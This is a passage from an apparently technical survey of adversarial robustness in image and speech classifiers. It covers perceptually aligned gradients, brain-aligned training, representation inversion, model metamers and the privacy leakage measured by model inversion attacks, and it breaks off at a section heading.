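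JARN's accuracy was 50.0% after 5 attack steps, 27.6% after 10 and 15.5% after 20. It was still falling quickly when the test ended, a warning that a stronger attack might lower it further. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reported an accuracy of 0.26%. Chan and colleagues had also compared JARN with a network trained with a penalty on gradient size, which showed no robustness under the 20-step attack. But that network classified 95.7% of unaltered images correctly, slightly more than the standard network, so the penalty was probably too weak for a fair comparison.

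Another approach, used in *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019), is to train a network to copy the gradients of one that is already robust. This can transfer robustness between networks, but Ganz and colleagues point out that it can't show whether perceptually aligned gradients produce robustness, because the copied gradients come from adversarial training.

### Training toward chosen gradients

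Ganz and colleagues therefore used target gradients that didn't come from a robust classifier. They trained only on unaltered images, with the loss

cross-entropy + λ Σₜ [ 1 − cos(∇ₓ fₜ(x), g(x, t)) ]

Here fₜ is the logit for class t, and g(x, t) is the target for its gradient. The sum covers every class, so a photograph of a cat also teaches the network what its "truck" gradient should look like. The cosine depends only on direction, so the loss doesn't directly reward small gradients. They tried four kinds of target:

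- **One Image:** choose one training image r from each class and use r − x, the change that would turn x into r.
- **Class Mean:** use the average of all training images in the class as r.
- **Nearest Neighbor:** use the image closest to x in a limited sample from the class.
- **Score-Based Gradients:** use a diffusion model to estimate the score with and without a class label, then subtract. By Bayes' rule, ∇ log p(t | x) = ∇ log p(x | t) − ∇ log p(x).

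The diffusion model's estimates apply to noisy images, so the last method requires choosing a noise level. With too little noise, the two scores are nearly identical and their difference isn't meaningful. With too much, the target has little to do with the image. Ganz and colleagues used a medium level.

There is a simple reason to expect the Class Mean targets to help. If training succeeds, the gradients of the cat and dog logits are c(m_cat − x) and c(m_dog − x), where m is the average image of each class. The gradient of their difference is then c(m_cat − m_dog), which points along the line between the two averages. ℓ2 adversarial training favors this direction in the earlier example of two Gaussian clouds. In that example, the most accurate linear classifier gets 76% of cases right without an attack, but only 50% under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.1. A classifier whose gradient follows the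 line between the means gets 69% right without an attack and 66% under the same attack. This gain in robustness does not require the gradient to look like anything a person would recognize.

The CIFAR-10 results show the same general pattern. All robust accuracies in this table are under AutoAttack, with ε = 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞.

| Training | ResNet-18: unaltered | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Transformer: unaltered | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
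|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0% | 0% | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| One Image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% | 78.06% | 15.47% | 0.21% |
| Class Mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% | 78.98% | 13.73% | 0.17% |
| Nearest Neighbor | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% | 79.00% | 13.91% | 0.15% |
| Score-Based Gradients | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.1% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |
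| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |

Every kind of target made the ResNet much more robust, though accuracy on unaltered images fell by 12 to 15 percentage points. Only the score-based targets made the transformer substantially more robust. They also made it more accurate on unaltered images than standard training did, possibly because a transformer trained from scratch on a dataset this small needs the extra guidance.

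The method did especially well on STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images. Score-based targets gave 65.96% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, compared with about 46% for adversarial training. Even Class Mean gave 58.90%, so the advantage didn't come only from what the diffusion model had learned. On CIFAR-100, score-based targets and ℓ2 adversarial training were nearly equal under ℓ2 attacks, at 29.25% and 30.51%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, score-based targets raised ℓ2 robust accuracy from 2.37% to 25.21%, but ℓ∞ robust accuracy reached only 5.50%. The method also improved the ℓ2 robustness of a VGG-16 (an older convolutional network) and an MLP-Mixer (which uses neither convolutions nor attention).

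These comparisons make the method look closer to adversarial training than it probably is. The ResNet that Ganz and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks had a robust accuracy of 37.59%, while the Madry group's model has 44.04%. Ganz and colleagues' ℓ2 baseline had 60.82%, while Croce and Hein measured 66–73% for five published CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2 attacks. Some of the gap may be because the other networks are larger, but the model trained with the score-based method still has little more than half the ℓ∞ robust accuracy of the Madry group's model.

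Ganz and colleagues also added their loss to adversarial training. For a ResNet-18 trained against ℓ2 attacks, this raised robust accuracy by 0.91 points against ℓ2 attacks and by 3.89 points against ℓ∞ attacks. With TRADES, a variant that penalizes differences between the network's predictions on original and attacked images, robust accuracy rose from 43.54% to 45.78% against ℓ∞ attacks and from 57.41% to 62.66% against ℓ2 attacks. However, Croce and Hein measured 53.08% for the original TRADES network at almost the same ℓ∞ limit. The added loss may therefore have made up for weaknesses in this training run, and the experiment doesn't show that it would improve the best robust networks.

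### Alignment or smoothing

Training toward these targets fairly clearly makes networks more robust, but the robustness may not come from gradients people can recognize, because the targets could also smooth the network. The One Image target, for example, is r − x. If x moves by a small amount δ, the target changes by only −δ, so a network that matches it well near the training images can't have a gradient that changes direction abruptly. Attackers depend on small changes having large effects, and a steadier gradient leaves fewer such changes to exploit. The cosine loss can steady the gradient without rewarding small gradients.

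The targets may also remove off-manifold sensitivity. In a two-dimensional example by Ganz and colleagues, all the data lie on one line, in clusters that alternate between two classes. The Nearest Neighbor target points from one data point to another, so it runs along the line. Training toward it therefore penalizes any sensitivity at right angles to the line. Under a PGD attack, the resulting network had 75.5% accuracy and a standard one had 0%. This is alignment with the data and would work equally well for data that no person could interpret, although Ganz and colleagues regard it as a case of perceptual alignment.

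Ganz and colleagues have some evidence that the quality of the targets matters. Score-based gradients look most like changes to the object itself, and they gave the most robustness. Increasing λ also made the generated images more recognizable and the networks more robust. But a larger λ strengthens every effect of the loss, including smoothing, and they judged alignment by looking at pictures instead of measuring it. One Image targets also worked about as well as Class Mean, even though an arbitrary training picture is a crude guide to what a cat should look like. A cleaner test, which their main experiments didn't include, would use targets that vary just as smoothly and separate the classes equally well but look meaningless to people.

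Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested gradient size and direction separately on ImageNet, again using only unaltered images. Their penalty on gradient size, which came close to adversarial training in the earlier comparison, doesn't specify what the gradient should look like. The gap in robust accuracy between the two methods was 4.5 percentage points at ε = 4/255, but only 1.2 points at 2/255 and 0.4 points at 1/255. The two networks were about equally accurate on unaltered images, at 77.78% and 77.20%. A slightly stronger penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 by almost one point, to 52.48%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 1.5 points.

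Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a network with a loss that depends only on the gradient's direction. The loss is lower when the gradient of a class's logit has a higher cosine similarity with a map of edge strength in the image. The class is sampled from a sharpened version of the network's own probabilities. This network reached 35.02% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 76.80% accuracy on unaltered images. They took this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

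I would be more cautious about the word "perceptual" if the target is an edge map, because that target is the same for every class.

Adding the same shift to every logit could therefore satisfy this loss completely without changing any prediction. Edge strength is also never negative, so under this target, brightening any edge pixel should raise the score of whichever class is chosen, which is not how people recognize objects.

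The measurements fit this concern. The correlation between edges and logit gradients was +0.61 for the edge-trained network and +0.56 for the adversarially trained one, even though the edge-trained network's robust accuracy was 21 points lower. The edge-trained network's correlation was only +0.39 for loss gradients, which a shift common to all logits can't affect. Some of the apparent alignment may therefore come from a shift that doesn't affect the network's decisions. The robustness is still real under AutoAttack, and the most likely explanation is that learning to follow edges also made the network less sensitive elsewhere.

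### Readable gradients without robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed something close to the guarantee. Their "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis" is that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look interpretable to people. They built a classifier to support it:

1. Make copies of the image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, add noise, small shifts and color changes, and scale them all back to full size.
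2. Stack the copies and give them to one network.
3. Train a separate classifier on each of several intermediate layers, since an attack that fools the final layer often leaves earlier ones correct.
4. Combine their answers with CrossMax, a rule that rescales the logits and takes, for example, the third-highest value for each class, so that one badly fooled layer can't decide the result.

The reported robust accuracy without adversarial training was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Attacks that started from a blank image produced recognizable objects.

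The low-resolution copies could produce such pictures even in a non-robust network. One pixel in the 4-pixel-wide copy covers an 8 by 8 block of the original, so its gradient spreads over the whole block and adds broad shapes instead of noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan themselves found that attacks built from several resolutions draw recognizable images on ordinary pretrained classifiers.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the classifier with its released code and attacked it more carefully. Their plots of the loss around an image were full of spikes, mainly because of the random changes to the input, and CrossMax also obstructed the attack. They therefore made adversarial examples on a copy that averaged the layers' predictions instead of using CrossMax, and then tested them on the real classifier.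 They also averaged each gradient over many random runs. The table gives the classifier's accuracy as they strengthened the attack.

| Attack at ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Using the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
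| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These figures come from 100 test images, so they are uncertain by a few points, but the drop from 62% to 11% is far too large for sampling error to explain. Fort discovered that a bug in an earlier version of the evaluation allowed perturbations up to ten times too large, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the larger networks behind the 72% figure, or those with added adversarial training, because neither was public.

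The case is strong evidence against using readable gradients as a test of robustness. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier defense, ME-Net, that also had interpretable gradients and low robustness. Some of the successful small perturbations in the new evaluation did not look interpretable, which could support a narrower version of the hypothesis. That version would be of little practical use, though, because someone would have to find the strongest attacks before judging how they look, and those attacks would already show how robust the network is.

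### Training networks to resemble the brain

Researchers have also tried to align networks with human or animal vision using brain recordings. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) trained networks so that their representations became more like neural activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that recognizes objects. They reported that this improved adversarial robustness and agreement with human behavior.

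If resemblance to the brain generally produced robustness, existing networks that are more brain-like should also tend to be more robust. Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested this with 144 ImageNet models in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*. They scored the models on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, which compares networks with neural recordings and human behavior and also includes engineering tasks such as classifying distorted images. They measured robustness with AutoAttack at three small ℓ∞ perturbation limits.

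| Average score | Variance in robust accuracy explained at ε = 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioral | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

None of the relationships at 1/255 was statistically significant. An average can hide differences between benchmarks, and *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) showed that averaging all Brain-Score results can give behavior too much weight relative to neural data. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the average did. At the largest ε, the best neural benchmark compared responses to textures in V2, an early visual area, and the best engineering benchmarks measured whether a network classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict.

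These correlations don't show that resemblance to the brain causes robustness. Standard networks have almost no accuracy left at 1/255, so most of the variation there probably comes from the adversarially trained models in the collection. A benchmark could then predict robustness because adversarial training changes how networks process texture and shape. Such training doesn't necessarily make a network more brain-like overall. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found no improved match to macaque recordings in nine robust models. Hoak and colleagues also excluded seven networks with a front end modeled on the primary visual cortex, because gradient masking prevented a proper test. They suggest that earlier work may have overestimated the robustness of these networks.

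Training experiments give better evidence about causes, especially with good controls. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied networks whose next-to-last layer had been trained to match human brain scans from one of seven visual areas. Matching later areas gave more robustness than matching early ones. Matching random signals, or scans recorded while people viewed different images, didn't give the same benefit. Controls of this kind, which the gradient experiments lacked, suggest that the content of the brain data matters. But the robustness figures come from PGD attacks, so gradient masking could explain some of the differences.

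Shao and colleagues then asked whether the benefit comes from *spatial frequency*, which is how finely a pattern varies across an image. People recognize objects mainly through a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image, sometimes called the human channel. To find out which frequencies each network relied on, the researchers measured how the power of successful adversarial perturbations was distributed across frequencies. Networks whose perturbations had more power in the human channel were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image and −0.81 for the band from 56 to 112.

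Despite these high correlations, experiments that changed frequency use directly cast doubt on it as the explanation for robustness. In 30% or 50% of the training images, Shao and colleagues kept one band intact and scrambled the positions of patterns at other frequencies, which shifted the networks toward the chosen band. Favoring the human channel, either alone or together with low frequencies, made the networks less robust. Favoring low frequencies alone helped slightly at best, even though it shifted the networks' frequency use much more than training on brain data had. In a conference abstract, *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases* (2026), the same group reported no improvement from favoring either band when they used filtering and added noise, so even the small benefit may depend on the method.

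Most of the frequency-trained networks were also no more similar to the brain scans than ordinary networks were. Shao and colleagues think the useful features may happen to be concentrated in these bands, in which case training a network to use a band doesn't teach it which features to look for there. They suggest that brain-trained networks are more robust because they arrange images so that each category is more compact and easier to separate from the others. They haven't identified which part of this arrangement is responsible.

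## Images recovered from a representation: inversion, feature visualization and metamers

Shao and colleagues' explanation concerns how a network's later layers arrange images, which input gradients show only indirectly. A more direct way to find out what a layer has kept about a picture is to look for other pictures that produce the same activations. If the original shows a dog and every match shows the same dog, the layer has kept information about the dog's appearance, but if some matches look like static, the layer can't distinguish them from the original.

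Let R(x) be the representation of an image x at some layer. *Representation inversion* looks for an image x′ that minimizes

‖R(x′) − R(x)‖₂

The procedure is close to PGD, with a different goal:

1. Pass the target image x through the network and record R(x).
2. Choose a starting image x′, either noise or an unrelated photograph.
3. Compute the gradient of the distance with respect to the pixels of x′, keeping the network's weights fixed.
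4. Change x′ by a small step that reduces the distance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the activations match closely.

If the loss is half the squared distance between R(x′) and R(x), its gradient in step 3 is Jᵀ(R(x′) − R(x)), where each row of J is the input gradient of one activation. Each step therefore adds up the gradients of many activations, weighted by how far each activation is from its target. If those gradients look like noise, the changes to the image will too.

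The next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations and its input has 150,528 numbers, so a huge number of images fit any given representation. The image that gradient descent finds depends on the starting point and on what the network is sensitive to.

Suppose two numbers describe an image: the amount of visible content c and the amount of some static pattern s. The target image is (1, 0), and gradient descent starts at (0, 0) and searches for an image with the same activation. A standard network's activation is c + 10s and a robust network's is c + 0.1s, so the target's activation is 1 in both. The search matches this activation exactly in both networks, but it recovers different images. On the standard network it ends at about (0.01, 0.10), a faint trace of static with almost no content. On the robust network it ends at about (0.99, 0.10), which has the same amount of static but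 nearly all the content.

### Inverting standard and robust networks

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found much the same contrast in real networks. They inverted the next-to-last layer of standard ResNet-50s and of ResNet-50s adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0. Most of their examples come from networks trained on Restricted ImageNet, the version with nine broad classes that Tsipras and colleagues used. On that dataset, the robust network correctly classified 92.39% of unaltered images and 81.91% under a 20-step PGD attack. On the full ImageNet, the figures were 57.90% and 35.16%.

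When the search started from one photograph and was set up to match the representation of another, the standard network's result still looked like the starting photograph, even though its representation was nearly the same as the target's. With the robust network, the result looked like the target, with the same main features but different details, whether the search started from noise or from different photographs.

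Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the image could move from its starting point. The standard network's representation came close to the target within a short distance. The robust network's came close only when the limit was far larger than its training budget of 3.0, though some features of the target were visible in its images even under a tight limit. Adversarial training discourages large responses to changes within the budget, so a poor match at short distances is expected. The training does not cover changes well beyond the budget, so the poor match there suggests a more general change in what the network responds to.

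Inversion also worked for images unlike anything in the robust network's training data. Engstrom and colleagues tried photographs from ImageNet classes outside the nine used in training, and structured random patterns, and the reconstructions resembled the originals. The layer evidently keeps much more information than the network needs to choose among nine labels.

Inversion also makes it possible to blend two images. Averaging the pixels of two photographs gives a double exposure, with a ghost of each. Engstrom and colleagues instead averaged the representations and searched for an image x that minimizes

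‖λR(x₁) + (1 − λ)R(x₂) − R(x)‖₂

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the result changes from the second image to the first. With the robust network, the intermediate images looked plausible and had no ghosting. With the standard network, they looked much like ordinary pixel averages, which were also the starting points of the search.

The evidence for all of this is example pictures. Engstrom and colleagues chose many of them at random, which partly guards against cherry-picking, but they didn't measure how often people could recognize a reconstruction.

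### Maximizing one activation

*Feature visualization* uses the same search to study a single activation. Instead of matching a whole representation, it looks for an image that makes activation i as large as possible:

maximize R(x₀ + δ)ᵢ over δ

The starting image x₀ can be noise or any photograph. (Applied to a class logit, the same procedure draws an image of that class.)

With a standard network, this search easily produces a large activation, but the picture usually looks meaningless or much like the starting image. Researchers have therefore added *image priors*, rules that favor natural-looking pictures. A prior might penalize rough textures, shift and rotate the image at random during the search, or restrict the search to the outputs of an image generator. This makes it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network and which from the prior. Even with priors, Engstrom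 and colleagues found no clear concepts in the next-to-last layer of a standard VGG16, a network known for unusually good visualizations.

The robust ResNet-50 needed no priors. Maximizing a given unit's activation for 200 steps produced the same recognizable pattern from different photographs and from noise. The test photographs that activated the unit most strongly also contained that pattern, which is useful evidence because they don't depend on the maximization. Stopping the maximization early added a feature such as stripes to a photograph and left most of the rest intact.

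A recognizable pattern only partly describes what a unit does, because it shows the input that produces the strongest response. A unit that responds most strongly to stripes may also respond moderately to many other things.

### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, offer a possible explanation for why adversarial training makes individual features readable. They argue that ordinary training learns most of each useful feature but mixes in small amounts of all the others, which adversarial training removes.

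They assume that every image is a sparse combination of patterns from a fixed dictionary:

x = Mz + ξ

The columns of M are d patterns at right angles to one another, z gives the strength of each pattern, and ξ is noise. Only about k of the d strengths are nonzero in any image. The label depends on the sign of a weighted sum of the strengths. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and ordinary training gives a typical useful unit weights of roughly

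w ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) · Σ ±Mⱼ′

with constant factors left out. The first term is one clean pattern. The sum, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a *dense mixture*, contains a little of every other pattern, with a sign that depends on whether the pattern counts for or against the label.

If there are 10,000 patterns and each image contains 25 of them at a strength of ±0.2, each image has length 1 and each pattern has a weight of ±0.0025 in the mixture. The 25 patterns in a natural image contribute ±0.0005 each and mostly cancel, leaving a response of about 0.0025. An attacker can instead add a small amount of every pattern, choosing each sign to match that of the pattern's weight. A perturbation of length 1 adds 0.01 of each pattern, so it contributes 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.0025 = 0.25, which is 100 times as much. The calculation is the same as in the coin-flip example, with patterns in place of pixels.

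The mixtures build up because each step of gradient descent moves the weights toward whatever correlates with the label on average, including the weighted sum of all the patterns. Ordinary training doesn't remove the mixtures because natural images barely activate them, but adversarial examples do. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, for this kind of data, ordinary training gives nearly perfect accuracy on unaltered images and almost no accuracy under small ℓ2 attacks, even with unlimited training data. Further training on one-step adversarial examples changes the weights only slightly, but it makes the network robust to every perturbation of the same size on nearly all images.

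This also suggests why gradients become readable. In the example, one unit's clean pattern has a length of 1, and its mixture has a length of only 0.25. But the gradient of the output adds up all the active units. If 25 units are active, one for each pattern in the image, their clean patterns point in different directions and add up to a length of 5, while their mixtures are nearly identical and add up to 6.25. The mixtures then contribute more to the gradient than the patterns do, and purifying each unit leaves mainly the patterns in the image.

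The theory requires strong assumptions. Besides assuming sparse data, Allen-Zhu and Li fix the output weights, raise the units' thresholds on a set schedule, and start adversarial training from a normally trained network. They acknowledge that natural images have much more structure than sparsity, and leave the extension to deeper networks open.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show something similar in AlexNet and ResNet-34. Adversarial training changed most units' weights only a little but raised the ResNet's robust accuracy from 0% to over 42%. Visualizations of its deeper layers changed from a car mixed with other patterns to a cleaner car. But the small change in weights is weaker evidence than it seems, because training that starts from a network's existing weights may end near them anyway.

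Purification also differs from the explanation by Melamed and colleagues, in which the static in standard gradients is left over from random initial weights. Such leftovers would differ between networks, whereas separately trained networks should have similar dense mixtures because these come from the data and labels. Allen-Zhu and Li use this similarity to explain why adversarial examples made on one network often work on another.

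### Testing whether people recognize the result

Vision scientists have long studied *metamers*, physically different stimuli that look the same. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same yellow because they have the same effect on each of the eye's three types of color receptor. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to artificial networks. A *model metamer* is an image or sound that produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as a natural one, so a successful inversion is also a model metamer.

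Researchers can test an inversion on people. If a layer ignores only differences that people also ignore when they recognize objects, people should recognize every metamer of a dog photograph as a dog. This is roughly the reverse of a test with adversarial examples, because an unrecognizable metamer looks completely different to people but leaves the network's answer unchanged. A network could pass either test and fail the other.

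Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran the test on a large scale. They started from noise and took 24,000 gradient steps to minimize

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A and A′ are the activations for the natural stimulus and the metamer. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched better than those of any chance pairing among a million pairs of training examples, by three different measures. The network also had to give the metamer and the original the same label. In a feedforward network, matching one layer also matches every later layer, but the earlier layers can still differ.

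The visual experiments used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph, so nobody could recognize a metamer from having seen the original. About 20 people took part in each experiment.

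The researchers began with five standard ImageNet networks, four of which then ranked among the top 11 on a benchmark for predicting brain responses. They later added five networks trained on larger datasets. The results were similar for all ten. People easily recognized metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs, but recognition fell from layer to layer and was near chance by the last. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers had no detectable pattern. The networks still classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs.

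The same thing happened with two speech networks trained to identify the word in the middle of a two-second recording. Both first convert the sound into a *cochleagram*, which shows the energy in each frequency band over time and imitates processing in the ear. Participants typed the word they heard, choosing from 793 possibilities. They could understand metamers from early layers, but those from late layers sounded like noise.

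Feather and colleagues then tried to find out what would make late metamers recognizable.

| Change | Effect on human recognition of the metamers |
|---|---|
| Self-supervised training, which uses no labels | Sometimes better in middle layers, still close to chance at the end |
| Training on images with altered textures, so that shape matters more | No improvement |
| Training with random perturbations | Much less recognizable than with adversarial perturbations of the same size |
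| Standard network, with a smoothness prior added to the search | Better, but not as good as with adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | Much better in late layers, but worse than for natural images |

The two controls rule out some simple explanations for the benefit of adversarial training. Random perturbations of equal size expose a network to just as much altered data, so the extra variety alone doesn't explain the benefit. The smoothness prior removes much of the fine-grained noise from a standard network's metamers, so the benefit doesn't come only from smoother images.

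Adversarial training made the metamers of both image networks studied in detail, a ResNet-50 and an AlexNet, easier for people to recognize. It also helped with the speech networks in most cases, and helped more when the perturbations altered the cochleagram instead of the raw sound. But people still failed to recognize many metamers from late layers. They had only 16 answers to choose from, so they could choose correctly even when a picture was badly distorted. The true gap between metamers and photographs is therefore probably larger than the measured gap.

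### More robustness did not mean more recognizable metamers

Feather and colleagues concluded that something about adversarial training makes a network's metamers more recognizable, but that the degree of robustness doesn't explain the benefit. Across 26 visual networks, robustness correlated with recognition of final-layer metamers at 0.73, but most of this came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and all the others. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

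They also compared two modified AlexNets that seemed about equally robust. One had less *aliasing*, the false patterns that appear when a layer discards values without blurring first. The other began with fixed filters modeled on the primary visual cortex and added noise to their responses. The first network's metamers were much more recognizable, although mainly in the middle layers.

This second comparison is less convincing than the first. Hoak and colleagues excluded networks with this kind of cortical front end from their own study because of gradient masking, so the second AlexNet may be less robust than it seemed. The weak correlation among adversarially trained networks doesn't have this problem, although 25 networks are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

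### Good-looking inversions and unrecognizable metamers

Engstrom and colleagues call robust representations "approximately invertible", while Feather and colleagues report a large gap between robust networks and people. Both groups studied a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 perturbations of size 3, but their results are compatible, partly because they used different standards of comparison. Robust inversions look impressive next to those of standard networks. Feather and colleagues found the same improvement, and the gap appears only when the comparison is with a natural photograph.

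Viewing conditions also affect how people judge a reconstruction. Engstrom and colleagues print each reconstruction beside its target, so readers know what to look for and can take their time. A brown shape with two dark spots can pass for a good reconstruction of a dog when it appears next to the original photograph, but participants who see the shape alone for 300 milliseconds may not recognize it.

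The two groups also drew their main conclusions from different layers. Engstrom and colleagues inverted the next-to-last layer, which has 2,048 activations. Feather and colleagues went on to the final layer, which has only 1,000 outputs, one per class, and so constrains the image less.

A metamer can also contain the right content and still be hard to recognize. In the earlier two-number example, suppose the search on the robust network starts from noise at (0, 0.5) instead of (0, 0). It ends at about (0.94, 0.59), so nearly all the content is there, but a person has to make it out through the original static. The search doesn't remove the static because the network's activation barely depends on it.

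A successful inversion therefore shows that the layer retains visible features of the target and that following its gradients can recover them. The metamer test is stricter because it requires *every* image with those activations to look like the same kind of object. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because gradient descent doesn't sample evenly from all possible metamers and may miss unrecognizable ones. A network that copied its input would also pass, although it couldn't classify anything.

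Nobody can run the test in the other direction by computing human metamers, because that would require access to the activity of a person's whole visual system. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) approximated it with feedback from participants. They started from a photograph, altered its texture statistics in directions taken from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and adjusted the size of the changes according to whether people could tell the difference. People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early layers than to changes based on its later ones. Kamao and colleagues interpret this as worse alignment in early processing, whereas people fail to recognize metamers mainly when these are generated from late layers. The tasks differ, since participants judge whether two images look different in one and identify what an image shows in the other. The comparison between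 layers also depends on how one equates the sizes of changes in early and late layers.

### Matching several networks at once

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Like people, the other networks could not recognize most late-layer metamers from standard networks, but they recognized more of those from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 layers of visual networks and 144 layers of speech networks, recognition by other networks closely tracked recognition by people. The researchers concluded that most of the mismatch with people comes from quirks of the individual network, and that adversarial training removes some of them.

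The correlation is evidence against the idea that standard networks all share a way of recognizing images that people lack, because the networks would then recognize one another's metamers. It doesn't show that networks and people use the same features, since nearly any competent observer would recognize a clear picture of a truck and none would recognize a truck in an image that looks like noise.

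It also suggests a remedy, which is to search for an image that matches the target's activations in several networks at once. In the two-number example, suppose we add a second standard network with an activation of c − 10s. The image (0.01, 0.10) gives the first network an activation of about 1 but gives the second about −0.98. Only the target, (1, 0), gives both an activation of 1. Matching both networks recovers the target even though neither is robust, because their weaknesses differ and cancel out.

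Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this with sets of three or four networks. The search cycled through the networks in a set, taking ten steps to match each one. They then tested the metamers on about 25 networks not used in the search. For layers 80% of the way through the networks, average recognition was about 42%, compared with usually below 20% in their earlier experiments.

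Late-layer metamers matched to several ordinary convolutional networks at once were recognizable, even though none of the networks had adversarial training. This fits the view that much of the problem is specific to each network. If all the networks had the same dense mixtures, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, matching several of them would not help much. Real networks could have both shared and network-specific flaws, though, since adversarial examples often transfer between them.

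Transformers did worse. Metamers from standard transformers looked unnatural, and other networks seldom recognized them. Those from robust transformers looked natural but were still hard for other networks to recognize. Lukas and colleagues suggest that these metamers preserve realistic textures but lose details that convolutional networks need. The researchers didn't test any of the metamers on people, relying instead on the earlier finding that how well other networks recognize a metamer predicts how well people do. That prediction may fail for robust transformers, because a network could still fail to recognize an image that looks natural to people.

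### Exposure of training data

Representations that are easy to turn back into images can also be a privacy risk. In a *model inversion attack*, someone with access to a face classifier tries to reconstruct the face of a person in its training data. The attacker has only the person's label, not their representation, and uses an image generator to search for a face that the classifier assigns to that label. The generator limits the search to realistic faces, so parts of the classifier's gradient that point away from them have no effect. A classifier whose gradients mostly follow visible facial features should therefore be easier to exploit.

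In 2019, Mejia and colleagues reported that adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to model inversion. Torp and colleagues later found that, for three privacy defenses, a network's accuracy on unaltered and adversarial images almost perfectly predicted how much information it leaked. But this relationship did not hold for other defenses or for adversarially trained networks, which seemed to leak far less than their robustness implied.

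Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, argue that weak tests caused much of this failure. They compared nine privacy defenses, an undefended network, two levels of adversarial training and one other common training method. Adapting the attack to the networks under test raised measured leakage on one face dataset by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. Some of the largest increases were for defenses that had been reported as the most private. As with gradient masking, a failed attack can make a network look safe.

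The measure of success was also unreliable. Researchers usually count a reconstruction as successful if a separate, standard classifier identifies the right person. For one adversarially trained network, the standard classifier identified the right person in 43.0% of the reconstructions, while an adversarially trained classifier did so in 90.1% of the same images. Smith and colleagues don't treat either figure as the true success rate. The adversarially trained classifier may be better at recognizing visible facial structure, but it may also be biased toward reconstructions from networks trained the same way.

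With the adapted attacks and the robust classifier, the original formula's pseudo-R² on the wider set of networks rose from 0.317 to 0.740, where 1 is a perfect fit. It was 0.952 for the three original defenses. Robustness is therefore a useful but inexact warning sign of leakage.

Avoiding adversarial training doesn't make a face classifier private, however. In the same experiments, an undefended ResNet-152 leaked a recognizable face for 82.3% of its targets under the usual attack and 96.9% under the adapted one. Achieving both privacy and robustness is difficult in practice because the defenses that reduced leakage also tended to reduce robustness. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a defense can avoid this tradeoff.

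## Generating and editing images with a robust classifier's gradients

The model inversion attacks needed an image generator to keep their faces realistic, but gradient ascent on an adversarially trained classifier can produce recognizable pictures without one. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this to generate and edit images using only a classifier. For each dataset, they adversarially trained one ResNet-50 against ℓ2 perturbations, with no extra training for image generation. The ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate.

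### Drawing a picture of a chosen class

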